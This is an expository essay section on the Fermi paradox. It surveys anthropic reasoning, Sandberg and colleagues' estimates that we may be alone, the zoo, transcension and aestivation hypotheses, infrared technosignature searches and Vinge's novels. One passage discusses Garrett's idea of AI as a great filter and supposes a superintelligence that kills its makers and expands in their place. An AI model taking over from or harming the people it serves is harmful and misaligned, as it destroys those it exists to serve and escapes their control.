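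The most serious difficulty is how to count our own existence as evidence. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were random members of some group of observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption is that they should also favour theories on which more observers like them exist.

Tristan Cook tried both self-indication and self-sampling in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. With self-indication, he became almost certain that many loud civilisations lie in the part of the future that light from Earth can reach. With one version of self-sampling, he was about 85% confident that there are none, although the answer changed if he assumed that planets around long-lived stars could support advanced life. In *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson called the work impressive but disputed Cook's claim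 that part of the original analysis was mistaken.

Suppose one civilisation in a thousand grows until it has a billion times as many members as each of the others. The odds would then be about a million to one that a randomly chosen person belongs to one of the large civilisations. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* uses this kind of reasoning to predict that we should belong to a civilisation spanning the galaxy. We do not, so either hardly any civilisations grow that large or something is wrong with the reasoning.

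### Whether anyone else is there

The Fermi paradox may not need explaining. Sandberg and colleagues think it comes from treating guesses as measurements. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate of star formation, the share of planets with life and how long a civilisation lasts.

Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the mistake with nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, that multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star. Someone who puts each factor at 0.1 gets a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, this means about 100 civilisations on average, and almost no chance that there are none. But if each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because some combinations give far smaller products.

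The factors that determine how many civilisations exist are very uncertain, especially the chance that life begins at all. Using their own judgement of current science, Sandberg and colleagues put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%. Their average estimate is 27 million detectable civilisations in our galaxy, but the median is only 0.32. The possibility of enormous numbers of civilisations raises the average without making an empty galaxy unlikely.

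The absence of aliens then raises these probabilities. How much depends on what people think they have failed to see:

| Evidence | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

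Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion depends mostly on their range for how likely life is to begin, which is a judgement. Finding life on Mars that began separately from life on Earth would undermine that judgement, because life could hardly be so rare if it had begun twice around one star. Until someone finds such evidence, their argument is a good reason not to be surprised that we have detected no other civilisations. Hanson and colleagues start from different assumptions, but they too expect our galaxy to contain few or no other civilisations.

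If humans are the only civilisation in the galaxy, no older one will decide what happens to them. Their descendants could be the first to reach other planets with life and decide whether to leave those planets alone.

### Neighbours who keep to themselves

Other explanations assume that advanced civilisations do exist nearby. They differ in what they would leave to a younger civilisation:

| Explanation | What the older civilisation does | What the younger one keeps |
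|---|---|---|
| Too strange to interact with | Lives in ways nobody else recognises | Whatever the older one does not happen to use |
| Transcension | Withdraws into very small, dense computers | All three levels of agency, with the stars left free |
| Zoo | Protects younger worlds and hides | Survival and self-government, but no say beyond the boundary |
| Aestivation | Sleeps until the universe is colder | Self-government until it uses something the sleepers want |

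Vinge suggested that alien civilisations might be so weird that there is no way to interact with them. Bostrom disagreed because he expected a superintelligence to colonise space whatever it was like. His answer seems right on this point, since a mind with incomprehensible thoughts can still use starlight, give off heat and take planets apart. Strangeness therefore does not explain why the stars look untouched, though it does explain why nobody has talked to us.

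The futurist John Smart thinks advanced civilisations will turn inward instead of expanding among the stars, using ever smaller and denser structures until they live in something like a black hole. He calls this the transcension hypothesis. Fast minds do have a reason to stay compact, because distant signals would seem very slow to them. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, a signal to the nearest star would seem to take more than four million years to arrive. But a compact civilisation might still want more matter and energy, and sending a few machines to fetch them would take few of its resources.

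In 1973 the astronomer John Ball suggested that older civilisations might have set the Earth aside as a kind of zoo or wilderness, much as India keeps visitors away from the Sentinelese. Under this hypothesis, people cannot see their keepers, so they would probably make their own decisions without knowing that someone else had set limits on them, and might discover the limits only when they tried to leave.

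In 2017, Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis, which is that advanced civilisations might be sleeping until the universe is colder, when they could do more computing with the same energy. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. A civilisation that saved its energy for the distant future might therefore erase up to 10^30 times as many bits. It might leave machines on guard to protect its supplies while it slept.

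Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that civilisations do not need to wait for the universe to cool. A civilisation can already dispose of the disorder that computing creates by transferring it to other physical systems that are not yet fully disordered, and those systems absorb disorder no better in a colder universe. Stars also burn fuel during the wait, so a civilisation planning to sleep might want to extinguish them first.

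Exceptions are a problem for all these explanations. Suppose a thousand civilisations decide independently, and each has a 99% chance of staying quiet. The chance that all of them stay quiet is about one in 23,000. Even if each has a 99.9% chance, the chance that all do is only 37%. The astronomer Jason Wright and his colleagues call it the "monocultural fallacy" to assume that every civilisation, and every group within it, will choose alike.

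Under the zoo hypothesis, the keepers could stop any exceptions. The first civilisation to spread might become a singleton and forbid anyone else to expand. A message takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so the singleton could not command everything from one place, but it could leave a copy of itself at every star with the same instructions. It would then have to ensure that the copies did not change over millions of years.

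Carl Sagan and William Newman imagined cruder guards, machines that hunt other civilisations' self-copying probes. Kipping cites a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan, who found that such machines generally would not reduce the number of probes much. A singleton that got everywhere first would have an easier task, since it could stop new civilisations before they launched any probes.

### Civilisations that destroy themselves

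Vinge thought that intelligence might be a "self-lethal adaptation", and that this would explain the Fermi paradox better than the Singularity does. In 2024, the astronomer Michael Garrett made a version of this argument about AI in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* He suggested that AI may become dangerous before a civilisation has secure settlements on other planets, and that technical civilisations may typically last less than 200 years.

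Such short lives would leave few civilisations to detect. If a new one appeared in the galaxy every 100 years and each lasted 200, only about two would exist at any time, probably tens of thousands of light years apart.

But a machine that killed its makers would survive them and, if it wanted resources, could expand in their place. A takeover by a superintelligence would therefore explain the silence only if the machine also failed or did not expand. Garrett's explanation works better for a war fought with AI weapons, which might leave nobody and nothing able to expand.

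Self-destruction must also be almost universal to explain the silence. If it stopped 99% of a thousand civilisations, ten would survive, and one might be enough to fill the galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues found that silence is only weak evidence of this danger. When they updated their estimates on the absence of aliens, the median estimate for how often life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation fell by at most about half. The silence is mostly evidence that few civilisations ever begin, so it gives humanity little reason to expect an early end.

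### Looking for waste heat

A civilisation that used a large share of a star's light would have to get rid of the heat. A Dyson sphere around a star like the Sun, at the Earth's distance, would have an outer surface at roughly 120°C and would glow mostly in the infrared. Astronomers can look for stars or galaxies that are too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared.

In 2015, the Ĝ survey searched about 100,000 galaxies for infrared waste heat from civilisations using starlight. According to Sandberg and colleagues, it found no civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight, and only a small number of galaxies that could contain one using more than half. The survey could have missed a civilisation using 10%, because ordinary dust also absorbs starlight and gives off infrared. It could also have missed one that started recently, because astronomers see a galaxy 300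 million light years away as it was 300 million years ago, and a civilisation could have settled it since.

Searches of single stars have produced a few candidates. In 2024 Project Hephaistos examined about five million stars and found seven with more infrared light than the team could easily explain. Other astronomers soon noticed radio sources close to three of them, which suggested that dusty background galaxies were producing the extra infrared. In 2025 they published sharper radio images of one of these sources, which looked like a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its centre.

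*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that such surveys make loud, galaxy-wide civilisations look rare or absent but cannot rule out machines that spread quietly. It proposes searching closer to Earth for weak signs of technology or for old artefacts, such as objects on the Moon that spacecraft images might show. A genuine artefact would establish that somebody had been here, but finding none on the Moon would settle much less, since quiet machines might have passed by without stopping.

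Loud civilisations, if they exist, are probably very far away. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the field, reports models in which the nearest expanding bubbles, each containing many galaxies, are around a billion light years from Earth. Hanson and colleagues suggest that if the changes inside a bubble are subtle, astronomers could look for its edge, which would appear as a long circular arc across the sky.

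### Vinge's two thought experiments

In two novels, Vinge explored what a Singularity would mean for those outside it. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), some people have shut themselves inside "bobbles", spherical fields in which time stops. When they come out, everyone else has vanished. Some 50 million years after the disappearance, about 300 survivors are trying to gather enough people to restart civilisation.

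No more advanced civilisation rules the survivors, but they do not know what happened to the rest of humanity. Some think that humanity passed through a Singularity and left, while others suspect an attack. The ruins fit either explanation. An astronomer looking at a silent galaxy has a similar problem, because a civilisation that has transcended and one that has killed itself could both leave empty planets behind.

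Missing the Singularity has spared the survivors from rule by superhuman minds, but they are still unequal. Those who entered their bobbles shortly before the disappearance brought far better technology, and they dominate the people who left earlier.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), superhuman minds are still present, and the laws of nature vary across the galaxy. Superhuman "Powers" can exist only in the galaxy's outermost region, the Transcend. The Beyond lies further in, and many ordinary civilisations there trade and travel faster than light. The Slow Zone, further in still, contains the Earth and allows neither faster-than-light travel nor superhuman machines.

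Lesser civilisations are safe mainly because the Powers cannot think properly in the lower zones, and most Powers lose interest in lesser minds anyway. This protection fails when human researchers awaken an ancient Power, the Blight, which has learned to act in the Beyond by taking control of the people there. The lesser civilisations cannot stop it alone. A device from another superhuman source saves them by pushing the Slow Zone outward over the Blight, but this also strands or destroys many civilisations in its path.

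Vinge's zones are fictional. Light from distant galaxies suggests that atoms there obey the same laws as atoms here, so a superintelligence could probably work anywhere it could find energy. The nearest real equivalent to the zones is the expansion of space, which protects anyone living in the most distant galaxies from every civilisation in ours, however powerful. Civilisations within the Milky Way have no such protection from each other.

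### Silence and mercy

People could be alive either because stronger civilisations spare weaker ones or because no stronger civilisation has reached the Earth. Human survival therefore does not show that any older civilisations are merciful, since nobody would be here to consider the question if ruthless settlers had arrived a billion years ago.

An invented example shows the difference between the two assumptions that Cook compared. Suppose older civilisations are already expanding, and a million planets would each produce a civilisation like ours if left alone, but only a thousand of those planets are in regions that no older civilisation has reached. All million younger civilisations appear if the older ones are merciful, but only the thousand in unreached regions appear if the older ones are ruthless.

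A young civilisation in this example sees an empty sky and wonders which kind of universe it lives in. If both were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now:

| | Merciful civilisations can be seen | Merciful civilisations hide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1,000 to 1 that the strong are ruthless | Even |
| Self-indication | Even | 1,000 to 1 that the strong are merciful |

What the silence implies depends on the share of young civilisations that see an empty sky under the self-sampling assumption, and on their number under the self-indication assumption. The same silence can therefore favour either answer or neither, and philosophers have not agreed on which assumption to use. If no civilisation has expanded, which Sandberg and colleagues consider quite likely, the silence is not evidence of how powerful civilisations behave.

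We have found no sign of alien civilisations, which counts against the hopeful possibility that our galaxy is full of powerful ones that openly protect their younger neighbours. But we cannot tell an empty galaxy from one whose protectors hide perfectly, because both would look the same.

If a civilisation had enclosed most of a galaxy's stars but left those with living planets shining, that would be direct evidence of mercy. The infrared surveys of galaxies could not have revealed this pattern, because they measured each galaxy's light as a whole.
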